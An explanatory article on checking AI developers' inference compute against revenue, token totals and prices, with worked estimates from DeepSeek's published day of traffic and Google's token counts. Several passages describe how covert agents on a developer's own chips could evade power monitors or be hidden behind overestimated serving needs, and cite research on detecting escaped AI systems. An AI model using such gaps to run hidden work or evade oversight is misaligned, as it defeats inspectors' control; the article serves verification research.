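# Checking an AI developer's inference compute against its revenue, token counts and prices

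## What is being compared, and why a gap might matter

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek develop large language models. They train these models on specialised chips, then run them on similar chips to answer paying customers and free users. Serving customers produces commercial data such as revenue, price lists, user numbers and, at some companies, published counts of the text processed. An outside party, such as a regulator or an inspector under an international agreement, might need to find out what a developer's chips are doing. If the developer says that they serve customers, the outside party could check whether its sales support that claim.

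This is one part of a larger problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI rules into subgoals, one of which is to confirm that nobody uses known data centres for large undeclared workloads, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Its general approach is compute accounting, which means measuring the total compute used and checking that declared workloads add up to nearly all of it. This would be done with security features on the chips, network taps, power meters, interviews and whistleblowers. Sales figures are less precise, but some of them are already public, and an inspector can read them without entering a data centre.

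### Basic terms

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and developers measure paid use in tokens. Inference means running a finished model, and inference compute is the chip time it takes. "Serving" is inference that answers customers or free users. Research compute is the chip time used for training, experiments and other model development. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half research and half inference, even though the company has around one billion users.

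Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel, and in decode, they produce the output one token at a time, rereading stored results from the earlier text at each step.

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match a fleet's total rate of 8-bit operations, based on specification sheets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the rate for one H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Two fleets with the same H100e count can still serve different numbers of tokens.

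Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip, a node (a server holding several chips) or a rack processes, for a given model and request length. It depends heavily on request length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips, all running the open model Kimi K2.6, could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips could generate 500 million per second.

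Utilisation is the share of available chip time spent on useful work, averaged over busy and quiet hours. A developer that buys enough chips for its busiest hour will leave some idle at night. Engineers also use the word for the operations a chip performs as a fraction of its theoretical maximum. Baker and colleagues report that this fraction ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on workload, hardware and implementation. Throughput already includes this fraction, so a calculation that applied both would count it twice.

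### Three routes from commercial records to chips

Implied serving capacity is the number of chips a developer needs for serving if its commercial records are right. Suppose a developer has a fleet of 10,000 H100e, one million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and no free users.

The most direct route starts from tokens:

chips = tokens per second ÷ (throughput per chip × utilisation)

The developer reports 20 million tokens per second, input and output together, averaged over the year. One H100e handles 10,000 tokens per second of this traffic when busy, and utilisation is 50%, so each chip averages 5,000 tokens per second and the developer needs 4,000 chips. The reported total and the per-chip throughput must count the same kinds of tokens. Google has claimed 1.2 billion tokens per second, which very likely includes input. Assuming eight input tokens for every output token, Epoch AI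 estimates that around 130 million of these are output. Dividing the full 1.2 billion by an output-only throughput would overstate the number of chips about ninefold.

Few developers publish token totals, whereas revenue figures are more common. The second route therefore starts from money and reaches tokens by way of the realised price, i.e. the revenue actually received per million tokens, which discounts may push far below the list price:

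tokens = revenue ÷ realised price

The invented developer earns $120 million a year. At a realised price of 20 cents per million tokens, that revenue corresponds to 600 trillion tokens a year, or about 19 million per second. Serving them would take 3,800 chips by the first formula.

There is a shortcut that avoids tokens altogether:

chips = revenue × serving cost per dollar of revenue ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours)

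If serving costs the developer 60 cents for each dollar of sales, it spends $72 million a year on serving. Renting a chip at $2 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year costs $17,520, so $72 million pays for about 4,100 chips. This version leaves out throughput and utilisation, because a customer who rents a chip by the year pays for its idle hours too. However, the shortcut depends on a trustworthy figure for serving cost. The usual place to look is cost of revenue, the accounting line for the direct cost of what a company sold.

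Epoch AI has applied the same division to Anthropic. From press reports that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, it estimated a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. Dividing that by an effective price of $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year gave 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, even though the press had reported the spending. The result is an estimate of Anthropic's whole fleet because the spending covers research as well as serving. Calculating implied serving capacity would require using only the serving part of the bill.

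The cost of serving a model, per dollar of revenue, depends on who is selling it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) converts chip time per token into dollars at a rental rate of $2 per H100-hour and compares the result with what providers charged in 2024 for two of Meta's open Llama 3 models. The providers appeared to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips, which means that more than half of each dollar of revenue went on chips. Any competitor could host the same models. A developer with a model of its own can presumably charge more, so each dollar of its revenue would imply fewer chips.

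The third route starts from users:

tokens per day = users × requests per user per day × tokens per request

Each of the million subscribers makes 200 requests a day, which is plausible if a coding assistant issues many requests for each instruction the user types. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The total is 1.8 trillion tokens a day, or about 21 million per second, which again implies about 4,200 chips.

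The invented results all fall between 3,800 and 4,200 because the invented inputs are consistent with one another. Results from real inputs vary more. Epoch AI applied the users route to the world's software engineers, who number about 30 million and 47% of whom used AI daily in a 2025 survey. It had two reports of use per person. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which comes to around one million output tokens per person per day. Some of Apple's engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens at Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 prices or 25 million at Kimi K2.6 prices. The resulting estimates of total demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Much of that twentyfold range comes from not knowing which model the money buys, and the money route has the same problem.

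### The unexplained remainder

The quantity of interest to an inspector is what remains after subtraction:

unexplained remainder = actual capacity − implied serving capacity − all other declared uses

If the invented developer declares 5,000 chips for research and nothing else, the remainder is 10,000 − 4,000 − 5,000 = 1,000 chips, or a tenth of the fleet. This result depends on the assumed utilisation of 50%. At 40%, serving needs 5,000 chips and the remainder is zero. At one third, it needs 6,000 and the remainder is minus 1,000. The remainder is small compared with the numbers used to calculate it, and an error in any of them changes it by the same number of chips.

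Actual capacity is also uncertain to anyone who cannot count the chips. Ownership is a poor guide, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and Google rents part of its fleet to other companies. Chips a company has bought may also not be installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that around 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the same date is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That interval is wider than the half of the fleet that would have gone to inference. An inspector who could count the chips would remove most of this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about how much capacity serving requires.

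A positive remainder means that the developer has more chips than its sales and declarations explain, but we can't tell the cause from the remainder alone. The developer may have done more research than it declared. Where the estimate starts from revenue, free users will also produce a positive remainder, since their tokens occupy chips and bring in no money. Internal use by the developer's own staff and agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) has the same effect, because nobody outside pays for that inference. The remainder may also include diverted compute, which is chip time used for work that the developer has not declared and is not permitted to do.

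A negative remainder means that the developer appears to have sold more than its chips could serve, so something in the records or the arithmetic must be wrong. The developer may have overstated its sales. Another company may be hosting the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, and some of that revenue can appear in the developer's books although the chips are not in its fleet. Epoch AI reckons that its compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic may shift by around 10–25% depending on how such arrangements are treated. A conversion factor may also be wrong, for example because the inspector assumed too low a throughput or too low a realised price. A negative or zero remainder does not rule out diversion, because an error of this kind can offset it.

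### Why look at sales at all

Because this comparison can go wrong in so many ways, an inspector might prefer to measure the chips directly. This works well for some purposes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen open models and a range of non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But a model secretly running as an autonomous agent is also doing inference, so the classifier would label it correctly without showing the inspector whom the inference was for.

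The same holds at the scale of a whole data centre. Training alternates between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this cycle to detect training when the declared workload is inference. On simulated power data, with an operator who makes no attempt to hide, the method catches at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Inference has no steady cycle like this, because serving software adds and removes requests at every step. The method treats inference as innocent, so it would not flag covert agents, which run on inference.

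*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to examine whether a power meter could at least show that more computation ran than the developer declared. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, a power trace cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work (the figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format). A schedule built to match the expected energy hides at least 0.41 times that capacity. The bound on hidden work falls only with further checks, such as re-running the declared work under observed conditions, and then to 0.059 at best.

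Request length is a possible clue, since agents tend to work with long inputs, but paying customers run agents too. Examining the developer's public products doesn't help much either. Baker and colleagues point out that this would miss deployments that are not public, such as disinformation farms or cyber attacks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly call inference difficult to monitor because all of it has to be known and monitored.

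Commercial records can link chip time to a payer, which physical signals cannot. Ordinary paid serving produces an invoice, while agents run secretly on the developer's own chips cost as much to run but bring in no customer revenue. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks for public traces of AI systems that have escaped human control, makes a related point about agents that rely on access to inference and don't need to steal a model or acquire training chips. It argues that detection of these agents shifts towards patterns of model calls and anomalies in inference cost. Such agents may be buying inference from a commercial provider, which would leave a bill to inspect. On the developer's own chips, the anomaly would be an unbilled cost. However, free users, staff and authorised internal agents also produce unbilled costs, at far larger volumes than a cautious diverter of compute would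 need.

For this reason the check can give grounds for questioning the developer, but it cannot by itself prove a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that even under their more exact form of compute accounting, an honest party may fail to account for its compute, e.g. because the verifier overestimated how efficiently the party runs its chips. For ambiguous findings they propose first requesting clarification and then conducting a focused investigation. Pausing computing clusters and imposing partial penalties are much higher on their scale of responses. The invented developer with 1,000 chips too many would receive a letter asking what those chips run. To settle the matter, it would have to answer with job logs or user counts that the inspector can check.

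## DeepSeek's published day of traffic: from tokens and prices to chips

DeepSeek has published its traffic, chip use and prices for a single day, so the token and money routes can be tested on real figures. On 1 March 2025, it described on GitHub the system that served two of its models. V3 is a general chat model, and R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The figures run from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February, Beijing time, and cover all user requests from the website, the app and the API, which developers pay to use when their own software calls a model.

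Over those 24 hours the models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. Of the input tokens, 342 billion (56%) were cache hits, meaning that DeepSeek had already processed the same text and could read the stored results from disk. This avoids most of the prefill work. Serving took 226.75 nodes on average and 278 at the busiest time. Each node holds eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia built for the Chinese market, so DeepSeek used 1,814 chips on average. At its assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had charged R1's prices for every token.

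### From tokens to nodes

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate nodes and reports an average throughput for each. A prefill node handles 73,700 input tokens per second and a decode node produces 14,800 output tokens per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

input: 608 billion ÷ 86,400 ÷ 73,700 = 95.5 nodes

output: 168 billion ÷ 86,400 ÷ 14,800 = 131.4 nodes

The total is 226.9 nodes, compared with a reported average of 226.75. Some reposts wrongly give the two throughputs as per chip rather than per node. Using those figures would give 227 chips, an eighth of the true number.

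The agreement is too close to be independent evidence that DeepSeek's numbers are true. DeepSeek rounded its throughputs to three digits, and the rounding alone could move the total by half a node in either direction. If its engineers had measured throughput on fully busy nodes, the calculation should have given well below 227 nodes, because nodes in service spend part of their time waiting for requests. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it got the throughputs, but most likely it divided the tokens in each stage by the node-hours assigned to that stage. In that case the calculation above only undoes the division, and it would return 227 nodes even if DeepSeek had made up the token counts. The match shows only that the published numbers are consistent with one another. It also suggests that the throughputs already allow for idle time, so an inspector who multiplied them by a utilisation figure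 would count idle time twice.

An independent test needs throughput figures from someone other than DeepSeek. The best candidate is *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the research organisation LMSYS, which ran DeepSeek's model with open-source serving software on 12 nodes of eight H100s each. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each node handled 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second. At those rates, DeepSeek's output would need 87 nodes. The benchmark presumably used uncached prompts, so its input rate should be applied only to the 266 billion input tokens that missed DeepSeek's cache, which would need 59 nodes.

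That makes 146 nodes, or 81 fewer than DeepSeek reported. The result supports the disclosure to within a factor of two, but an inspector who relied on it would have been left with about 645 unexplained chips, more than a third of those in service. Several ordinary factors could explain a gap of that kind. A benchmark keeps its nodes busier than a live service does. DeepSeek's chips also had to reread more stored text, an average of 4,989 tokens for each output token. And the H800 has slower links between chips than the H100, which matters for a model spread over many nodes.

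Other benchmarks would have put the inspector's estimate much further off. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measures how many tokens a chip can process when each user must receive them at a given speed. At 50 tokens per second per user, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74.2 tokens per second per chip, and at that rate DeepSeek's output alone would have needed some 26,000 chips. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second per chip at the same user speed for the H200, a later version with more memory, so the same output would have needed about 2,000. DeepSeek's users received only 20–22 tokens per second, and slower delivery lets a chip serve more users at once. So the inspector would need to know how fast the developer's service delivers tokens to each user, as well as which model and chip it uses.

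DeepSeek's input throughput includes cache hits, so it would be too high for a developer whose customers rarely resend the same text. If none of the 608 billion input tokens had been in the cache, and if prefill time depends only on fresh tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 218 nodes for input and about 350 for the whole service.

### From money to chips

The theoretical revenue is easy to rebuild from R1's three prices.

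| Type of token | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cache hit | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, cache miss | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

The total is $73 above DeepSeek's figure, which rounding in the token counts can explain. Output makes up 22% of the tokens and 65% of the dollar total.

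DeepSeek describes the result as a "cost profit margin" of 545%, meaning that profit would be 5.45 times cost. As a share of revenue, the more usual measure, the margin is 84.5%, and chips cost 15.5 cents per dollar of sales. The Star's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025) points out that the costs exclude research and training. The margin is therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's profits, but excluding those costs is right for estimating how many chips serving needs.

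Suppose that DeepSeek had really collected the $562,027, and that an outsider knew this figure and the $2 chip-hour but nothing about costs. The simplest assumption is that price equals cost, so that every dollar of revenue paid for a dollar of chip time:

$562,027 ÷ ($2 × 24 hours) = 11,709 chips

The true number was 1,814 chips, so the estimate is about 6.5 times too high. *Inference economics of language models* suggests that hosts of open models have costs of at least about 50 cents per dollar of revenue. Assuming 50 cents would still give about 5,850 chips, more than three times the true number.

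Overestimating the chips used to serve customers helps a developer hide other uses. If a developer owned 11,700 chips, used 1,814 to serve customers and ran undeclared agents on the rest, an inspector who assumed that price equals cost would attribute the whole fleet to serving customers. The inspector would miss nearly 9,900 chips, or 85% of the fleet. The more profitable the service, the more chips the developer could hide from an inspector who makes this assumption.

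DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical $562,027 for three reasons: V3 is much cheaper than R1, the website and app are free, and customers pay less at night. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, only API access was generating revenue. Each dollar of actual revenue therefore corresponded to more chip time than the theoretical margin implies. If actual revenue had been 15.5% of the theoretical figure, the two errors would have cancelled and the naive outsider would have got the number of chips right.

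The true share was probably even lower. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of the company's finances, who put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the total for 2025. That implies about $7 million for all of 2025. ThePrint reported at the time that the theoretical revenue came to just over $200 million a year.

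Spread evenly over 2025, $7 million is about $19,000 a day. An outsider who assumed that price equals cost would infer about 400 chips from this revenue. One who knew the 15.5 cents and applied it would do worse, inferring about 60. The late-February day may not have been typical of the year, so these figures are rough, but it is clear enough that both estimates are too low. An inspector who relied on either would accuse an honest developer of hiding well over a thousand chips that were serving free users. Knowing the margin on paid traffic makes the estimate worse unless one also knows how much traffic was unpaid.

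### Chips that change jobs at night

The average of 226.75 nodes conceals a daily cycle. DeepSeek's users are busy during the day, when the company deploys its serving software "across all nodes". At night it takes some nodes out of service and gives them to research and training. The time they spend there follows from the published peak and average:

peak held all day: 278 × 24 = 6,672 node-hours

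actual serving: 226.75 × 24 = 5,442 node-hours

difference: 1,230 node-hours

With eight chips per node, the freed nodes provide 9,840 chip-hours a day, equal to 410 chips running around the clock. An inspector who visited at the busiest hour and took it as typical would overstate the compute used for serving by 23%. At the day's average rates, the freed nodes could have processed another 175 billion tokens, nearly a quarter as many as DeepSeek's users sent and received.

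DeepSeek says this time goes to research, and nothing in its disclosure suggests otherwise, but an outsider couldn't use the disclosure to check. A developer who wanted to run agents in secret could use the same hours, on nodes that already hold the model and the serving software, and declare the time as research. Revenue and token counts would look the same in both cases. A power meter might be more useful, since nodes that ran inference all night would lack the training cycle that Kimpson and colleagues detect. But research also involves a good deal of inference, for example when staff test a new model, so the absence of the cycle would only justify asking the developer what the nodes were doing.

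At the peak, DeepSeek used 2,224 H800s for serving, slightly more than the 2,048 it used to train V3 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Its disclosure is unusually full but omits the size of its whole fleet, so an inspector could not subtract the serving chips from the total to find how many were left for other uses.

In August 2026 DeepSeek began to use prices to flatten its daily traffic cycle. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, API calls cost twice as much from 9 am to noon and from 2 to 6 pm, Beijing time, as they do at other hours. If customers move less urgent work to the evening, DeepSeek will need fewer chips at the peak to serve the same number of tokens. It will also earn less from those tokens, although serving them will take as much computation as before.

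### How far the figures still apply

DeepSeek does not appear to have published comparable figures for any other day. The later entries in its *open infra index* (2025), the public list of its infrastructure releases, are the V3 hardware paper and an article on open-sourcing its inference engine. More recent figures have reached the press through investors and others close to the company, and they concern money more than tokens.

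The most useful of them are two profit margins for the first seven months of 2026. Zhang Yaqi (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays a gross margin of 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% for the company overall. The API margin means that serving paying customers cost about 17 cents per dollar of revenue, close to the 15.5 cents of February 2025. The models and prices changed between the two periods, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

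The gap between the two margins gives a rough measure of unpaid use. Total cost of revenue was about 263 million yuan. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, as United Daily News (2026) reports, paid traffic accounted for about 81 million of this. The remaining 182 million, or 69%, presumably went mostly on the free chatbot, which carries no advertising and earns nothing. At $2 per chip-hour, the total would rent about 3,850 chips for the seven months and the API part about 1,200, so an inspector who used only the API margin would miss more than two thirds of the serving fleet.

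Even 3,850 chips look few next to DeepSeek's spending. According to Zhang, the company spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over the same seven months, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Cost of revenue was only 2.4% of the 11 billion. Yet founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in September that just under 30% of the company's computing power goes to inference and the rest to training, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026). These figures need not conflict, because the 11 billion includes chips that DeepSeek bought outright. Their cost enters the accounts over several years, and some of them may not have been running yet. Dividing serving costs by infrastructure spending would therefore understate the share of computing power used for inference.

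The factor for converting revenue into chips can also change within weeks. In August, DeepSeek raised its API prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their former level, according to etnet. If the cost of serving a token stayed the same, the serving cost per dollar of revenue fell from 17 cents to between 4 and 7 cents. Over a few months, DeepSeek's annual run rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a year) rose from under $500 million to $1 billion. Because prices more than doubled, revenue could have doubled without any extra tokens. Tian Feng, an analyst interviewed for Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China's AI commercialization?*, may still be right that price rises alone would not explain so fast a jump and that demand grew. An inspector who still used July's margin in September would conclude that DeepSeek needed twice as many chips.

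Token counts for DeepSeek's models have grown. The Global Times article cites OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, for a count of 19.6 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model in the last full week of September. This is 2.8 trillion a day, 3.6 times DeepSeek's entire daily traffic in February 2025. City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding* gives a larger daily figure from the coding platform OpenCode, which counted 8 trillion tokens on 1 August for the earlier V4-Flash, 5 trillion of them free. But anyone can host DeepSeek's open models, so some of these tokens may have been processed on other companies' chips.

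The throughputs are the most out of date of these figures. The V4 models of April 2026 have a new design for attention, the part of a model that looks back over earlier text, and LMSYS (2026) built new serving software to suit it. The V4 models also store many of their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in a 4-bit format, whereas V3 and R1 used 8 bits for most of their arithmetic. NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* reports that V4.1-Flash followed in September and cut the memory needed per token of stored text from 3,514 to 890 bytes. This lets a chip hold more conversations at once and so produce more output.

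Software can change throughput just as much with no change in the model or the chip. According to SemiAnalysis, V4 hardly worked at first on chips made by Nvidia's rival AMD, but engineers made it run more than 100 times faster on them within 26 days of its release. DeepSeek is also moving more of its training to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. If it moves serving to those chips too, the H800 throughputs and the price of $2 per chip-hour will no longer apply.

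An inspector in late 2026 could therefore reuse the method of the February 2025 calculation, but would need new values for almost everything in it. Some may come from a share prospectus, since DeepSeek hopes to list in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). A prospectus would normally include audited cost of revenue, but for this calculation the accounts would also have to separate free use from paid use, and rented chips from owned ones.

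## Google's token totals: how much computing a token takes

Unlike DeepSeek, Google publishes its token counts without the number of chips that processed them. Estimating that number requires a throughput (tokens per second per chip), which Google hasn't released for its own models and chips. The best substitute is the calculation behind Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens the world's recent Nvidia chips could generate, although it is for a different language model.

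### What the totals count

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announces the totals at company events. In *I/O 2026* (2026), his speech at the company's developer conference in May, he reported over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). That is about 1.2 billion tokens per second, the figure Epoch AI cites. On an investor call in October 2025, Pichai (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion a month, up from 980 trillion in July.

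Google reports the traffic through its APIs more often. The figures for early 2026 come from Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* (2026) and *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and July's comes from *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The latest, from 28 October 2026, is in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). The table converts all the figures to tokens per second.

| Date | All products | APIs only |
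|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3.7 million | |
| May 2025 | 180 million | |
| July 2025 | 370 million | |
| October 2025 | 490 million | 120 million |
| February 2026 | | 170 million |
| April 2026 | | 270 million |
| May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 320 million |
| July 2026 | | 370 million |
| October 2026 | | 530 million |

The totals cover all of Google's "surfaces", Pichai's word for its products. These presumably include AI Overviews, the summaries above search results that reach 2.5 billion people a month, and the Gemini app, which had 900 million monthly users in May. Pichai doesn't separate input from output, and he doesn't say how large the models are or whether the count includes input that Google had already processed and stored. The total also doesn't measure sales, since only about a quarter of May's tokens went through the APIs and AI Overviews are free. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described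 it as consumption by customers.

Some of the tokens may come from Google's own use. In the same speech, Pichai said the company's internal developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That is about 35 million per second. He did not make clear whether the total includes these tokens, but if it does, they are 3% of it.

May's total appears to be the latest for all products. If the APIs still carry about a quarter of the traffic, as they did in October 2025 and May 2026, Google now processes about 2 billion tokens per second, based on October's API figure. But two months are weak evidence that the share is constant, so the calculations below use May's total.

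### From a rack of chips to tokens per second

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the open model Kimi K2.6 runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips. In theory, the rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Stored in 4 bits each, the trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A typical request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For each stage of inference, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, and uses the longer time because chips can do much of both at once.

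In prefill, every input token requires a multiplication and an addition for each active weight, plus further operations for attention:

operations per token = 2 × active weights + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

Keys and values are lists of numbers that the model stores for each token. Attention compares a new token with the stored keys and then combines the values, doing this in several parallel "heads" in every layer. For Kimi K2.6, the first term is 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for 8,000 input tokens, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Attention raises the total time to about 1 ms per request.

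The rack takes 0.9 ms to read the weights from memory, but it does this only once per batch of requests. For a batch of 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 100 ms and moving the data still takes about 1 ms. The speed of prefill therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the rack does arithmetic.

Memory is the bottleneck in decode because the rack must read the weights again for every output token. This takes 868 ms for 1,000 output tokens, however little arithmetic there is. Rereading the stored keys and values adds about 0.5 ms per request. The arithmetic for one request takes at most 0.5 ms (Epoch AI gives 0.3 ms at one point and uses 0.5 ms in the next step), so a rack that served one user at a time would spend nearly all of decode reading from memory.

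Batching solves most of this problem, because all the requests in a batch share each reading of the weights. By Epoch AI's formula, a rack produces about 1,150 output tokens per second when it handles one request at a time and about 109,000 when it handles 100.

Chunked prefill makes use of the arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode. While the rack waits for memory, it begins the prefill of the next batch. For a batch of B requests, the total time is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the data movement:

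time in ms = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The two are equal at about 869 requests, where the rack produces 667,000 output tokens per second. Running prefill and decode one after the other would take two thirds longer. Above 869 requests, arithmetic limits output, and adding users only slows the service for each of them.

A third technique, speculative decoding, reduces how often the rack has to read the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass. This triples decode speed at a given batch size but doesn't speed up prefill, so Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times. The gain disappears once arithmetic limits the speed.

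Epoch AI's full calculation accounts for attention overlapping less well with other work. The article gives the result as 610,000 output tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another, both slightly lower than the simple formula's result.

### Calibration against benchmarks

Real chips fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs from SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, on various Nvidia chips. Epoch AI adjusted three numbers to fit its predictions to the measured delays before the first token and between later tokens. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 ms. The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also covers the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the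 calculation otherwise leaves out.

With these corrections, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. The arithmetic correction alone would reduce the figure from 640,000 to 416,000, so the memory correction hardly matters for requests of this length.

The 400,000 figure is still uncertain, even though the corrections were fitted to 111 runs. Before the corrections, the calculation overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest throughput, but those runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. The 400,000 figure therefore extrapolates beyond the data. Epoch AI also fitted one set of corrections to all the chips and configurations, although some probably run more efficiently than others.

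### Longer requests

Request length matters more than any of these corrections. The arithmetic for attention over a whole input grows with the square of the input's length, and longer inputs also leave the rack more stored keys and values to reread for each output token. With 25,000 input tokens per request, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 simultaneous requests.

This is why Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock of these chips falls from 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input to 6 billion with 25,000 and 0.5 billion with 128,000. All three figures assume the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. An inspector who counted every chip correctly but didn't know how long the requests were could still be wrong by a factor of forty about how much output the chips can produce.

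The effect is much smaller for Google because its total very likely includes input, so when requests are longer, fewer of the 1.2 billion tokens are output tokens. The table below assumes that longer requests reduce a GB200 rack's output by the same proportion as the world fleet's. Epoch AI counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100e.

| Input and output per request | Output per rack, per second | Google's output per second | Racks | H100e |
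|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 400,000 | 133 million | 330 | 60,000 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 120,000 | 46 million | 380 | 70,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 million | 930 | 170,000 |

Going from the shortest requests to the longest nearly triples the number of chips. Epoch AI considers the first row the most natural for Google, since many of Google's requests presumably come from search and have short inputs. In the OpenRouter data it cites, the average request has about 6,000 input and 800 output tokens. Coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, and their sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

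These numbers are only illustrative. Google runs its own Gemini models, mostly on its own TPU chips. The H100e unit compares chips by their arithmetic and ignores memory speed, which greatly affects decode. The table also makes no allowance for periods of low demand and counts all input as processed from scratch. At DeepSeek's average rate on the day for which it published data, about 5,000 tokens per second per chip, Google's traffic would need about 240,000 H100e, four times the figure in the first row.

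### Setting the estimate beside DeepMind's chips

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google had 1.58 million H100e (median; 90% interval 1.01 to 2.55 million) for research at Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, and for inference with DeepMind's models. The 60,000 H100e in the first row of the table are 4% of the median and 6% of the bottom of the interval. The 170,000 in the last row are 11% of the median. The share would be smaller if the token total and the compute estimate were from closer dates. October 2025's 1.3 quadrillion tokens would have needed about 25,000 H100e at the shortest request length.

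An inspector who took these numbers at face value would be unable to account for over nine tenths of the chips. This gap would not be evidence of diversion, because most of the unexplained chips probably have ordinary uses, and much of the gap may come from errors in the estimates.

Research is likely to be the largest of these uses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.76 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category that it says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research at the end of the year. It also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that roughly 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind, which would be about 1.4 million H100e. Subtracting each figure from 1.58 million leaves roughly 580,000 H100e for inference in the first case and 210,000 in the second. Research has hardly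 slowed since. In July 2026, Pichai told investors that Google had begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4.

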